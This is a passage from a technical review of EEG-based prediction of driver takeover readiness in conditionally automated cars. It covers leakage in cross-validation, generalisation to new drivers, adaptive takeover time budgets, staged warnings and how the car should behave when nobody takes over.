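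Removing the overlap would not be enough, because two windows recorded a few seconds apart resemble each other even if they share no samples. This happens because EEG drifts over a session as electrodes shift, people relax or tire, and eyes get dry. Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, measured the effect in three sets of EEG recordings from 74 people doing n-back tasks. Their classifiers had to tell easier from harder versions of the task using non-overlapping two-second windows.

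They compared two kinds of test. One split the data regardless of the blocks in which people had done the task, while the other, a strict test, trained on the first block and tested on later ones. Ignoring the blocks raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points for the simplest classifier, up to 30.4 for the most flexible, and up to 17.1 for one that selected features from band power, as Huang and Zhang's models did. These figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. The tasks, classifiers and windows differ too much to justify subtracting 17 points from Huang and Zhang's accuracy, but inflation of that size is possible even without overlapping windows.

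White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, took recordings of people in different emotional states and swapped the labels of half the trials in each class, which hides any true difference between the classes. As Schroeder and colleagues recount, accuracy did not fall when cross-validation ignored the boundaries between trials, so the classifiers must have been recognising individual trials. Huang and Zhang could run the same check by shuffling the ratings between takeovers while keeping each takeover's 18 windows together. If accuracy stayed well above 40%, leakage would explain at least part of the accuracy they reported.

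### Recognising the driver instead of the state

Even when each takeover's windows are kept together, data can leak in a second way, because an EEG recording partly identifies the person. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an ordinary neural network identified the right person among 40 with 62.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance.

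If half the drivers in an experiment took over well in six of their eight takeovers, and the other half took over badly in six of eight, a model could be right 75% of the time by recognising each driver and always predicting that driver's usual result. It would be no use for timing a takeover request, because its prediction for a given driver would never change. It would also have no basis for predicting a new driver's result.

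Some differences between people may be real and still useful. Huang and Long report that emotional instability affects both EEG band power and drivers' sideways control during takeovers. A model could learn that connection and use it to predict which drivers, among those it was not trained on, tend to take over badly. A manufacturer might then give those drivers longer time budgets. Choosing when to request a takeover, however, requires a measure that changes as the same driver becomes more or less ready.

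### Choices made after seeing the results

Huang and Zhang tried nine recording lengths, from 5 to 60 seconds, and chose 20 seconds because it gave the best accuracy. They chose the number of features the same way. When researchers pick the best of many options on the same data they use to report accuracy, some of the advantage is luck, which will not recur in new data. Their statistical test of the nine lengths (p < 0.001) greatly overstates the evidence, because its sample appears to consist of 1,935 results, from nine lengths, five models and 43 random seeds, that all reuse the same 513 takeovers.

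The filter raises a smaller doubt because it was zero-phase, meaning it used samples from after each moment as well as before. If the researchers applied it to the continuous recording, the last windows before the request may contain traces of the signal from just after it, when participants looked up and reached for the wheel.

Li and colleagues took more precautions in their racing-simulator experiment. For the test within participants, they put all the EEG from any one track segment in either the training set or the test set, and left out training data recorded next to the test segments. They also rescaled the data and selected features using only the training set. Selecting features this way keeps the test data from influencing the model and requires only extra computing time.

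The hazards are another reason for caution. A recording that stops before the request cannot contain information about a hazard the driver has not yet seen. In *When Context Dominates*, the type of hazard affected the takeover much more than the driver's task did. If the hazard mattered as much for the ratings in Huang and Zhang's experiment, even a perfect reading of the driver's state would leave many takeovers unpredictable, and an accuracy of 84% from EEG alone would be surprisingly high. Huang and Zhang do not describe the order of the hazards. If it was regular, that might explain the accuracy, because slow drift in the EEG could have revealed how far the session had progressed and therefore which hazard was next.

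None of this proves a fault, because Huang and Zhang may have kept each driver's data together without mentioning it. Such an omission would be common. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of studies named their cross-validation method but only 25% detailed how they split the data. Repeating the analysis with all the data from some drivers held out for testing would settle the main doubt.

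### Beta power near a jaw muscle

Of the 15 features that contributed most to the prediction, 12 were measures of beta and three of alpha. The top two were both measures of beta at T8, an electrode on the right side of the head above the ear. Huang and Zhang suggest that T8 picks up activity in the temporal lobe, which takes part in many cognitive tasks.

T8 also lies over the temporalis, a jaw muscle, so some of this beta may come from muscle. Huang and Zhang used independent component analysis and removed muscle components by hand, but they had already filtered out everything above 30 Hz, where muscle activity is easiest to recognise, so they may have missed some. The tablet was on the participant's right, and turning the head to type could also have affected the signal at T8.

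A muscle signal might still predict how well a driver takes over, since a driver who clenches the jaw while typing may be too absorbed to respond well. But if the prediction relies on jaw tension or head position, a sensor on the jaw or a camera could replace the EEG cap. Repeating the analysis without the electrodes at the temples would show how much the prediction depends on them. Li and colleagues did a similar check. They left out electrodes at the edge of the cap and varied how strictly they discarded artefacts, and their accuracy remained well above chance.

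### Why models fail on new drivers and new days

People differ in brain shape, skull thickness, their usual rhythms and how they approach a task. Li, Yan and colleagues describe each person as having a separate probability distribution P(x, y), where x is the EEG and y is the state the model has to recognise. A model trained on some people learns a boundary between states that fits their distributions, but this boundary may be in the wrong place for someone else.

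One driver may have twice as much alpha as another in every state, which software can correct by rescaling. Differences in what a change in alpha means are harder to correct. If one driver takes over badly when drowsy, after alpha has risen, and another takes over badly when absorbed in typing, after alpha has fallen, a single rule about alpha will fail for one of them.

A driver-held-out test exposes both problems. With 69 drivers, the researcher splits the data by driver rather than by window, making five groups of 13 or 14 drivers. The model learns from four groups and predicts the takeovers of the fifth. Any step that uses ratings, such as choosing features, must use only the training drivers, and any baseline for a held-out driver must come from before the takeover. The researcher then combines the 18 predictions for each takeover into one, because the car has to make one decision.

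Accuracy can fall sharply when a model is tested on people whose data it was not trained on. Li, Yan and colleagues cite work in which it dropped from over 95% to about 60%, and in the hazard experiment by Yang and colleagues it dropped by about 20 percentage points. A 20-point drop would leave Huang and Zhang's model at about 63%, still well above the 40% expected from guessing. Testing that model on new people could therefore confirm that EEG has some value for predicting takeovers, even if accuracy were much lower.

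The loss depends on what the model has to recognise. Li and colleagues trained models on 10 of their 11 participants and tested them on the remaining one. Chance was 50% for every task in the table.

| What the model had to distinguish | Accuracy on a new person | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Straights from bends, watching a replay | 82.8% | 18.4 points |
| Straights from bends, driving | 78.5% | 22.4 points |
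| Driving from watching | 69.2% | 21.0 points |
| Straights from bends, both conditions pooled | 66.7% | 10.9 points |

The standard deviations matter as much as the averages. With an average of 82.8% and a standard deviation of 18 points, the model probably works almost perfectly for some people and hardly at all for others. A car would need to test how well the model works for its driver before relying on the prediction.

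A classifier makes more errors on a new day, even if it was trained on the same driver. The electrodes sit in slightly different places, and the driver may have slept badly or drunk more coffee. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, testing the same person on another day lowered accuracy by 8 points. One of the datasets that Schroeder and colleagues analysed came from people who returned one and two weeks after their first session. Using only the first day gave accuracies about 10 points higher than using all three. Part of that difference came from the experiment's design. Each task's repetitions came one after another on the first day, so drift in the signal helped the classifiers tell the tasks apart.

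A new driving situation can reduce a model's accuracy as much as a new driver can. *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that takeover models often fail in scenarios missing from their training data. A model trained only on takeovers for broken-down vehicles may not work for takeovers before a motorway exit.

### What calibration can recover

The obvious remedy is to adjust the model to each driver. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on each driver's own data from another day recovered about 12 of the 20 points lost, but participants had to spend hours being recorded in a gel cap.

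Calibrating on takeovers would be harder still. About one in five takeovers in Huang and Zhang's study was poor, so collecting ten poor examples from one driver would take nearly 50 takeovers, or about six hours in a simulator at eight takeovers an hour. Nobody could collect these examples on the road, because each poor takeover would endanger people.

A car could instead learn how a driver's EEG changes with workload by having the driver do an easy and a difficult task before setting off. The strict test by Schroeder and colleagues imitates this by training each classifier on two to five minutes of EEG per task and testing it on later blocks from the same person. Accuracy often did not exceed chance, and training on two blocks instead of one did not significantly improve it.

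The calibration task also has to resemble the situation in which the car will use the model. When Li and colleagues trained a model to tell straights from bends while people were driving, its accuracy on the replay was only 58.4%, not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. The same people were tested on the same track, and only their role had changed. This suggests that a model calibrated during the manual part of a journey may not work once the automation takes over.

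Other methods need EEG from the new driver but no labels, so the driver can just sit in the car. Li, Yan and colleagues call this unsupervised domain adaptation. One common version, feature alignment, makes the new driver's recordings statistically similar to the training recordings. For driver i, the software calculates the average covariance matrix C̄ᵢ, which describes how strong each channel is and how the channels vary together. It then transforms every sample:

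$$\tilde{x}(t) = \bar{C}_i^{-1/2}\,x(t)$$

After this step, every driver's channels have the same average strength and are uncorrelated on average. With a single channel, the formula divides the signal by that driver's usual amplitude. If one driver's EEG typically measures 10 microvolts and another's 20, both typical amplitudes become 1. Alignment can therefore correct for a thick skull or a generally strong signal, but it can't be used to tell whether a rise in alpha precedes a poor takeover in this driver, because the unlabelled recording contains no takeovers.

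Some methods need no data from the new driver. In adversarial learning, one network extracts features from the EEG and a second predicts from them which person the EEG came from. The first network is trained to make the second's predictions worse, which removes information about identity from the features. This could also remove real differences between drivers who tend to take over well and those who do not.

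Sleepiness detectors may transfer to new people more easily than detectors of workload or hazard perception. Kaveh and colleagues' in-ear sensor detected drowsiness in new people without personal calibration, but they did not test it on drivers.

### Models that combine EEG with other signals

Several groups have added other sensors to the EEG. In *Takeover quality prediction based on driver physiological state of different cognitive tasks*, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had 30 people do cognitive tasks in automated mode and then drive manually. They predicted takeover quality with XGBoost, another method that adds up decision trees. Their model takes account of a risk potential field, a map of how dangerous each position around the car is. *Driver Takeover Performance Prediction Based on LSTM-BiLSTM-ATTENTION Model* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses EEG, head movements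 and eye movements to sort takeovers into four levels of quality.

| Time window | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7–10 s | 87% |
| 5–7 s | 85% |
| 3–5 s | 85% |
| 1–3 s | 90% |

If these windows are measured back from the takeover request, accuracy barely depends on how early the car makes the prediction. That would help, because a prediction 7 seconds ahead leaves more time to act than one made 1 second ahead. But with 30 participants, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

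The combined accuracy does not show how much the EEG contributed. A driver's eyes and head indicate whether they are looking at the road, and that alone could explain much of the result. Training the model with and without EEG and comparing the two versions on the same held-out drivers would show the difference. This comparison is especially important because Chen and colleagues report 93.1% for their own model, which uses no EEG. They also describe an earlier model by Jun that sorted takeovers into excellent, good and poor from 12 EEG indicators, including the "eSense" scores that a consumer headset calculates.

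The accuracies of these models can't be compared directly because each experiment had its own hazards, time budget and definition of a good takeover. Four classes are also harder to predict than three. A model with 85% accuracy in one experiment may therefore be better than a model with 93% in another.

### A checklist for reported accuracy

A reader can test any claim about predicting takeovers from EEG with the following checks.

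1. Work out the score for always guessing the largest class. An accuracy of 84% is impressive if guessing gives 40% and worthless if guessing gives 90%.
2. Find the share of poor takeovers that the model recognised, and the share of its warnings that were false. If the paper gives only overall accuracy, the model may be missing most of the poor takeovers.
3. Count drivers and takeovers, not windows. Huang and Zhang's 513 takeovers yield about 9,200 windows, but the windows add no drivers and no ratings.
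4. Look for a statement that all of a driver's data stayed on one side of the split. "Five-fold cross-validation" alone does not establish this. Without such a statement, assume that the accuracy applies to drivers the model was trained on.
5. Ask when the researchers chose the window length, the features and the type of model. If they used the test data to choose, expect a lower accuracy next time. Use the average over seeds, not the best one.
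6. Check that the prediction used only signals available before the request, and that the software could have cleaned them live. Filters that use later samples and artefacts removed by hand both fail this check.
7. Check that the order of tasks and hazards varied between people. Otherwise the model may be detecting how long the session has lasted.
8. Look at the results for individual drivers. An average of 70% could mean 70% for everyone, or 90% for half the drivers and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, for the rest.
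9. Compare the model with one that has no EEG but knows what the driver is doing and where the driver is looking. Only the difference between the two counts in favour of EEG.
10. Read the definition of a good takeover. A model that predicts fast braking may say nothing about whether the driver checked the mirror.

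## Setting the moment of the takeover request

A prediction of how a driver will take over is useful only if the car acts on it. The simplest way is to lengthen the time budget by sending the request earlier when the driver seems unready. Whether this makes handovers safer depends on how often the EEG reading is wrong, how far ahead the car can detect that it will need the driver to take over, and the drawbacks of an unnecessarily early request.

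### A rule for the time budget

The car can choose the shortest time budget at which the chance of a late takeover stays below a set limit:

$$b^*(r) = \min\{\,b \le H : P(T > b \mid r) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here T is the takeover time, r is the current reading of the driver's state and b is a possible time budget. The limit ε is the share of late takeovers that the manufacturer will accept. H is the longest warning the car can give, which may be several minutes for a motorway exit but is only 10 seconds for the broken-down vehicle 278 metres ahead. If H is too short to meet the limit, the car should issue the request at once and reduce the danger in another way, such as by slowing down.

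Early requests have drawbacks. Without these, the car could always use the whole of H and would not need to measure the driver. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) points out that a driver who looks up long before the problem is visible may take the request for a false alarm and pay less attention. In an experiment that Liang cites, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds, and with 9 seconds they gave more attention to their non-driving task. The car's forecast is also less certain further ahead. A queue that it expects to reach in a minute may have cleared by then, so earlier requests are more likely to be unnecessary.

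Researchers disagree about where these costs begin to outweigh the benefits. Liang tabulates experiments whose recommended fixed budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, while older participants in Yin and Pan's study preferred 45 seconds over 15.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 20% of drivers are disengaged when the request comes and 80% are attentive. Takeover times in both groups are lognormal, so their logarithms follow a bell curve and the times have a long right tail, as real takeover times do. Attentive drivers have a median of 2.5 seconds and σ = 0.35, so about two thirds of them respond between 1.8 and 3.5 seconds after the request. Disengaged drivers have a median of 4.0 seconds and σ = 0.45, so about two thirds respond between 2.6 and 6.3 seconds. These numbers are made up for the example.

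The chance that a driver takes longer than the budget b is

$$P(T > b) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(b/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where m is the group's median and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a budget of 10 seconds, the chance is 2.1% for a disengaged driver and 0.004% for an attentive one. Across all drivers, 0.42% of takeovers are late.

An EEG detector that is right 80% of the time in each group, including for drivers whose data were not used to build it, would label 680 of 1,000 drivers "ready", although 40 of them are actually disengaged. It would label the other 320 "not ready", although half of them are attentive. With a limit of 0.1% for each label, the rule would give 10.4 seconds to drivers labelled ready and 14.6 seconds to the rest. The table uses rounder time budgets and compares them with budgets that ignore the EEG.

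| Policy | Budget if "ready" | Budget if "not ready" | Average budget | Late takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 s | 10 s | 10.0 s | 0.42% |
| Lengthen only | 10 s | 16 s | 11.9 s | 0.10% |
| Lengthen and shorten | 7.4 s | 16 s | 10.2 s | 0.42% |
| Longer fixed | 12.7 s | 12.7 s | 12.7 s | 0.10% |
| Longest fixed | 16 s | 16 s | 16.0 s | 0.02% |

Giving drivers labelled not ready 16 seconds to take over removes three quarters of the late takeovers. About four fifths of the rest come from the 40 disengaged drivers whom the detector labelled ready. If the car also shortens the time for drivers labelled ready to 7.4 seconds, the chance of a late takeover for each of these 40 rises from 2.1% to 8.6%, and the whole reduction in late takeovers is lost.

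Lengthening the time budget is safer than shortening it when the EEG reading may be wrong. A mistaken extension makes an attentive driver stop typing six seconds earlier than necessary, but a mistaken reduction may leave a disengaged driver too little time to respond. A car with an imperfect detector should therefore use it only to lengthen the standard budget.

The fourth row is less encouraging for EEG, because a car with no detector could also reach 0.10% by giving everyone 12.7 seconds. The detector therefore saves an average of only 0.8 seconds per request, which is a gain in convenience more than in safety. With a weaker detector that was right 65% of the time in each group, about the balanced accuracy of Yang and colleagues' hazard detector on new people, budgets of 10 and 16 seconds would average 12.5 seconds and leave 0.16% of takeovers late. Giving everyone 12.5 seconds would leave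 only 0.12% late, so it would be better not to use the EEG reading.

A sudden hazard allows neither a longer nor a shorter time budget. A budget of 16 seconds at 100 km/h requires 444 metres of warning, but the car detects the broken-down vehicle only at 278 metres. Shortening the budget to 7.4 seconds would mean waiting while the car travels another 72 metres towards the obstacle. For this reason, Liang's thesis covers only handovers that the car can foresee, such as those for the end of a motorway section, roadworks or bad weather.

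### Leaving time for the manoeuvre

The calculation counts a takeover as late only if the driver has done nothing by the end of the budget. Responding by then may be enough at the end of a motorway section, but a driver with an obstacle ahead also needs time to brake or steer. With the broken-down vehicle ahead, the driver has to start braking firmly within about 7.2 seconds of the request. If everyone slower than that counts as late, the share of late takeovers in the same made-up population rises from 0.42% to 2.0%.

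Liang's thesis deals with this by adding a buffer:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

If the car predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds and adds a 5-second buffer, the driver gets a time budget of 8 seconds. A driver who actually needs 5 seconds still has 3 left for the manoeuvre. The buffer matters because underestimating the takeover time can leave the driver too little time, while overestimating it mainly reduces comfort and efficiency. After each takeover, the car would measure how well it went and adjust how it sets the budget.

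To find the best buffer, Liang went back to the Delft simulator experiment, with its 7-second budget, and compared the time drivers had left after their first deliberate input with six measures of the takeover. Drivers who had 5 to 6 seconds left were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk, braked more gently and stayed further from a collision. Liang concludes that a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds is best.

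The experiment cannot establish that a longer time budget makes takeovers smoother, because every driver had the same 7 seconds. Drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left were those who responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have been more skilled or had lighter traffic around them, and either would also explain their smoother takeovers. A slow driver given a longer budget might therefore not take over equally well.

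The drivers' preferences are better evidence that 7 seconds was too short. After each takeover, they moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way. On average, they wanted more time, regardless of how much they had left.

Traffic affected these takeovers more consistently than the n-back task did. Denser traffic made all six measures worse. The n-back task lowered satisfaction, increased perceived risk and brought drivers closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, or whether they felt they had enough time. A car's existing sensors can count the vehicles around it, so a designer of adaptive time budgets should probably start with traffic and add the driver's state afterwards.

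Li, Hou and colleagues developed an earlier adaptive time budget based on the driver's visual distraction, the number of takeovers the driver had already made, and the time that should remain when the driver takes over. As far as Liang's review describes it, this budget did not use EEG. A later version added fatigue and traffic.

### Budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds

To separate the effect of the time budget from differences between drivers, researchers have to give the same people different budgets. A group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) did this while recording EEG, and published the work in two papers that probably describe the same experiment. *Tailoring Takeover Requests in Autonomous Driving to Mental Workload*, a short 2024 abstract by Jungbluth, Rekrut and colleagues, reports recording 43 people and keeping 40. The full 2025 paper, *Your Interface,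 Your Control*, reports recording 42 and keeping 37.

The abstract and the paper report different numbers of participants, which remains unexplained, but everything else suggests that they share data. Both describe 12 takeovers per person in a driving simulator, time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and the same model of 24-channel dry-electrode headset. The abstract's four authors all co-wrote the paper. Neither publication states that the data overlap, but it would be unwise to treat the two as independent evidence.

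According to the full paper, the simulated car drove itself through either a busy town or quiet countryside while participants searched for a letter on a screen or pressed a button when red dots appeared. The takeover request was a sound and a visual countdown, and participants took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The automation stopped working when the countdown ended, and there was no obstacle to avoid.

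The paper reports how much of the budget was left when participants pressed the button. Subtracting this from the budget gives average response times of 2.7 seconds with a 4-second budget, 3.4 seconds with 8 and 3.7 seconds with 12. Participants took only one second longer to respond with the longest budget than with the shortest, so seven of the eight added seconds became extra margin. This supports lengthening budgets, although a visible countdown and the absence of a hazard may have affected how long people waited. Because response times rose with the budget, the illustrative calculation, which keeps takeover times constant, slightly overstates the benefit of long budgets.

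The EEG results are harder to interpret. Jungbluth and colleagues calculated the theta/alpha ratio over 5 seconds before each request and 5 seconds after each takeover. Because the ratio varied so much between people and between recordings, they counted how often it was higher after the takeover than before the request, rather than comparing its absolute values.

| Time budget | Comparisons with a higher ratio after takeover |
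|---|---|
| 4 s | 68.3% |
| 8 s | 65.8% |
| 12 s | 60.8% |
| All | 65.0% |

One sentence in the abstract's description of methods refers to takeovers in which workload was higher before than after. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the results, the table caption and the discussion all state the opposite.

The overall figure of 65% is clearly above the 50% expected by chance. The percentages fall steadily as the budget gets longer, but the differences between budgets are not statistically significant. Jungbluth and colleagues could not tell whether the budget has no effect or whether the dry electrodes were too noisy to detect one.

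The rise after takeover is also of little use for timing a request. It shows whether the person is driving, which the car's own systems already register. Some of the rise may not come from the brain, because people move their arms, head and eyes more when they start steering. Timing a request would require knowing whether the ratio beforehand predicts a slow or poor takeover, and the abstract reports no test of that.

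The full paper analyses the same ratio differently. The ratio did not differ significantly between budgets (p = 0.31), between the two non-driving tasks (p = 0.33) or between town and countryside. It also did not differ significantly between driving after a takeover and a separate, fully manual drive (p = 0.51). These results do not contradict the 65%, which compares the periods before and after a takeover.

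In a questionnaire, participants rated time pressure significantly higher with a time budget of 4 seconds than with one of 12, but the EEG ratio did not reflect this difference. The researchers concluded that the method is "not mature enough for highly mechanical tasks such as driving" because drivers' movements disturb the signal too much. They had taken the method from an experiment in which people guided aeroplanes on a screen and hardly moved.

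The paper still recommends adaptive budgets of 12 seconds in complex surroundings and 8 seconds in simple ones. The EEG results do not support this, and the driving data give it little support. The budget had no significant effect on how participants controlled their speed or steering, and there was no sign that a longer budget helped more in town than in the countryside. The recommendation is a reasonable precaution, but the experiment did not show a benefit.

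### Systems that acted on live EEG

The DFKI researchers, Huang and Zhang, and van Miltenburg and colleagues all set the time budgets in advance and analysed the EEG afterwards, so no reading changed a request. Liang's thesis used no EEG. None of this work tested whether live EEG can improve the timing of a takeover request. The closest precedents are systems that used live EEG to change other tasks.

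Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used a person's EEG to switch tasks between manual and automatic control to find which EEG index best measured engagement. Under negative feedback, the system gave the person manual control when engagement fell and automated the task when it rose, which should keep engagement steady. Positive feedback reversed this rule, which should make engagement unstable. Of the four candidate indices, the one now known as the engagement index showed this difference most clearly.

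Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested whether switching helps people because it fits their brain activity or simply because it occurs. They divided 36 people into three groups. In the first, each person's own EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Each person in the second, "yoked" group received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, regardless of their own EEG. The third group received a random sequence. The first group tracked more accurately than either of the others and reported lower workload.

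A takeover experiment could use the same design. One group would receive longer time budgets whenever their own EEG indicated that they were not ready, and each yoked driver would receive the same budgets as a partner in that group. If both groups took over equally well, the benefit would come from longer budgets in general, which a car can provide without EEG.

The switching rule in Pope's system would be dangerous in a car. Under negative feedback, the system gives people control when their engagement falls. This works for a tracking task on a screen, where a mistake hurts nobody. A car that detects low engagement should give the driver more warning before handing over control.

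In *Improving Human Performance in a Real Operating Environment through Real-Time Mental Workload*, Kohlmorgen, Dornhege and colleagues tested a closed-loop system with seventeen people driving at about 100 km/h on a German highway in normal daytime traffic. Every 7.5 seconds, the drivers heard the German word for "left" or "right" and had to press the matching button as quickly as possible. In alternating two-minute blocks, they also had a demanding task, either counting down in steps of 27 or listening to one of two voices speaking at once.

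The researchers trained a detector on each driver's EEG from a first session. In a second session on the same day, the system suspended the button task whenever the detector indicated high workload. The detector was right more than 70% of the time (chance was 50%) for 11 of the 17 drivers during mental arithmetic and for 8 during the listening task. For one driver, it was right more than 90% of the time during both tasks.

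A handover for a sudden hazard would need a faster detector than the one Kohlmorgen and colleagues used. Theirs usually worked with 10 seconds of EEG, and shorter windows made it clearly less accurate. They also left the start of each block, typically 10 seconds, out of the accuracy figures because the detector had not yet had time to respond.

The detector also had to fit each driver. In 12 of the 17 people, alpha power increased at some electrodes under high workload, although most earlier studies had found a decrease. A fixed rule that treated high alpha as a sign of relaxation could have misclassified many of them.

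The researchers introduced the suspensions after the first six drivers. The remaining 11 reacted significantly faster on average in the second session, and reactions slowed only where the detector performed poorly. The average improved mainly because the system stopped presenting the task at moments when drivers would have been slow, not because they reacted faster under high workload. Practice may also have helped, since the session with suspensions always came second.

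A car can use this approach only when the handover can wait. Two minutes before a motorway exit, for example, it could delay the request by a few seconds until the driver finishes a difficult message. It would also need a deadline for issuing the request, since the driver might start another message straight away.

Kohlmorgen's detector had two thresholds. It changed to "high workload" only above the upper one and back to "low workload" only below the lower one, so small fluctuations did not make it switch back and forth. A car that sets time budgets could use the same method, with thresholds placed so that "not ready" is easy to trigger and "ready" requires strong evidence, because wrongly labelling a driver ready is the more dangerous mistake.

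### Warning in stages

A car can also respond to a reading by changing the timing of its warning. Liang describes a two-stage request, with a first signal to prepare and a second to act. If the driver appears unready, the car could give the first signal earlier without changing the timing of the second. Misreading an attentive driver as unready would then do little harm, because the driver could keep typing for a few more seconds after the first signal.

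Figalová, Chuang and colleagues tested a warning with more stages in *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers' Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*. Their 42 participants searched for a letter on a screen while a simulated Level 3 car drove at 100 km/h. For half of them, a strip of light around the windscreen changed from green to yellow, orange and red as the automation became less reliable. Yellow and orange lasted 3 seconds each and red 1 second, so the light gave 7 seconds' notice before the audible request. The other half saw green when the car was driving and red when they were. The colours depended on the car's state, not the driver's, but a car could use the same display to give unready drivers more notice.

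The paper concludes that the staged light made takeovers smoother, but the evidence is mixed. Jerk over ten takeovers showed no overall difference between the groups (p = 0.90), though it changed differently over time in each (p < 0.001). Without the staged light, the tenth takeover was jerkier than each of the first six, but the rise was not steady, as the seventh was smoother than the third, fourth and fifth. Drivers with the light showed no such rise.

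The measure itself is also unreliable. Figalová and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the jerk by its mean. Over a whole manoeuvre, positive and negative jerk largely cancel out, so the mean is often close to zero and small changes in it can make the result very large.

The light did not detectably increase workload, either in the participants' ratings or in the theta/alpha ratio. However, most participants learned to ignore the yellow stage, with good reason. The experiment included 14 false alarms alongside the 10 real requests, and a request followed 10 of the 24 yellow lights (42%), 10 of the 16 orange lights (63%) and 10 of the 12 red ones (83%).

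An early warning triggered by EEG would face the same problem. In the illustrative calculation, half of the drivers labelled not ready are attentive, so they would often receive warnings they did not need. If they learned to ignore the early warning, it would no longer work when they were disengaged.

The location of a takeover request also affects how drivers respond. In a separate experiment with 29 people, *Your Interface, Your Control* compared requests on a simulated head-up display, in the driver's line of sight, with requests on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Participants missed 3 requests on the head-up display and 15 on the tablet. When they responded, they were only 0.2 seconds faster with the head-up display, so its main benefit was fewer missed requests. Because this location doesn't disadvantage attentive drivers, a car could use it for everyone without reading their EEG.

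Early warnings are likely to be most useful for sleepy drivers approaching a planned handover. In the sleep experiment, people woken by the request took an average of 16.4 seconds to switch off the automation, so even the longest time budget in the illustrative calculation would be too short for many of them. A car that detected sleepiness 10 minutes before the exit could sound a first alert several minutes early and ask the driver to press a button. This would also directly check whether the driver was awake, and if there was no response, the car could repeat the alert or plan a stop.

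For a sudden hazard, the car can gain time by slowing down. If it brakes gently (2 m/s²) from 100 to 60 km/h as soon as it detects the broken-down vehicle, it reaches that vehicle after 14.8 seconds instead of 10. In the illustrative population, this would reduce the share of drivers who do not respond in time from 0.42% to about 0.04%, a larger improvement than the EEG detector achieved with its longer budgets. If nobody responded, the car would already have begun to slow for its minimal-risk manoeuvre. Slowing on a motorway creates a risk from traffic behind, so a reading of the driver's state might still help the car decide when that risk is worth taking.

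## Testing for safety and planning for failure

A car that uses EEG to time its takeover requests will sometimes get a wrong reading and sometimes none. The harm depends on the kind of error, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety. The table lists four failures, roughly from most to least dangerous.

| Failure | How it shows in use | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| False "ready" | The driver responds late, not at all, or without understanding the situation | Start slowing if no response comes within a few seconds |
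| Late reading | "Not ready" arrives after the request | Strengthen the warning or slow down, but never withdraw the request |
| No signal | A channel goes flat or noisy, or the driver takes the headset off | Use the standard time budget and the other sensors |
| False "not ready" | An alert driver gets needless warnings | Ask for a button press, and never stop the car on the EEG alone |

The detector can wrongly classify a driver as ready even when the electrodes work properly. If developers trained it on drivers with no task as examples of readiness, it may classify a driver whose mind is wandering as ready. *When Context Dominates* suggests that giving drivers a controlled mental task during automated driving might make their states more predictable than giving them nothing to do, though the experiment did not test this.

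A driver's failure to respond to the request suggests disengagement, even if the driver was labelled ready. In the made-up population used earlier to compare time budgets, 40 of the 680 drivers labelled ready (6%) were disengaged. Among those who have not responded after 5 seconds, the share is 45%, because few attentive drivers are that slow. The car should then disregard the label and brake. At 100 km/h, it would be 139 metres from the broken-down vehicle and could stop in time by braking at 2.8 m/s², which is much gentler than firm braking.

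This check looks only for a response, so it misses a driver who responds quickly without understanding the situation, such as the hasty driver who swerved into an occupied lane. Under UNECE's Regulation 157, the automation switches off when a driver who is holding the wheel overrides it by steering or braking. No minimal-risk manoeuvre follows, because the car registers the handover as successful.

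If the software keeps the last value when the signal is lost, it will go on reporting "ready" after the headset has come off. Each reading therefore needs a time stamp and an expiry time. Signal loss may also coincide with sleep, since a driver who nods off against the headrest can push an electrode out of place. If the signal disappears and the driver has touched nothing for several minutes, the car should ask for a button press. It should not demand a handover just because an electrode has come loose, since handovers are the risky events the system is meant to make safer.

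### When nobody takes over

Regulation 157 requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure. The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at that limit from 100 km/h takes 7 seconds and 96 metres. For a planned handover, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it reaches the exit. A car that holds 100 km/h during the wait must therefore issue the request at least 374 metres before the exit, even if the driver seems ready.

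The broken-down vehicle is only 278 metres away, so a car that waited 10 seconds without braking would hit it. The regulation therefore lets the car brake for an obstacle during the wait, to a standstill if necessary, and requires it to avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. If the driver sleeps through the request, a car that meets these rules should normally stop behind the obstacle.

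A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. The car has to choose the stopping place with the least risk, such as a hard shoulder, but if it cannot change lanes by itself, it stops in its own lane and stays there until someone drives it away. If the lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 83 will have to stop or steer round the car in the first five minutes.

Not all drivers who come upon a stopped vehicle will react sensibly. CEDR, an association of European road authorities, describes a simulator study in which 81 people in Austria, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom encountered one on a motorway. Most tried to pass it safely, but some slowed to walking speed and tried to make contact with the person inside. Braking harder would stop the automated vehicle sooner, but Beyerer, Doll and colleagues point out in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles* that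 full braking can cause rear-end collisions or a loss of grip.

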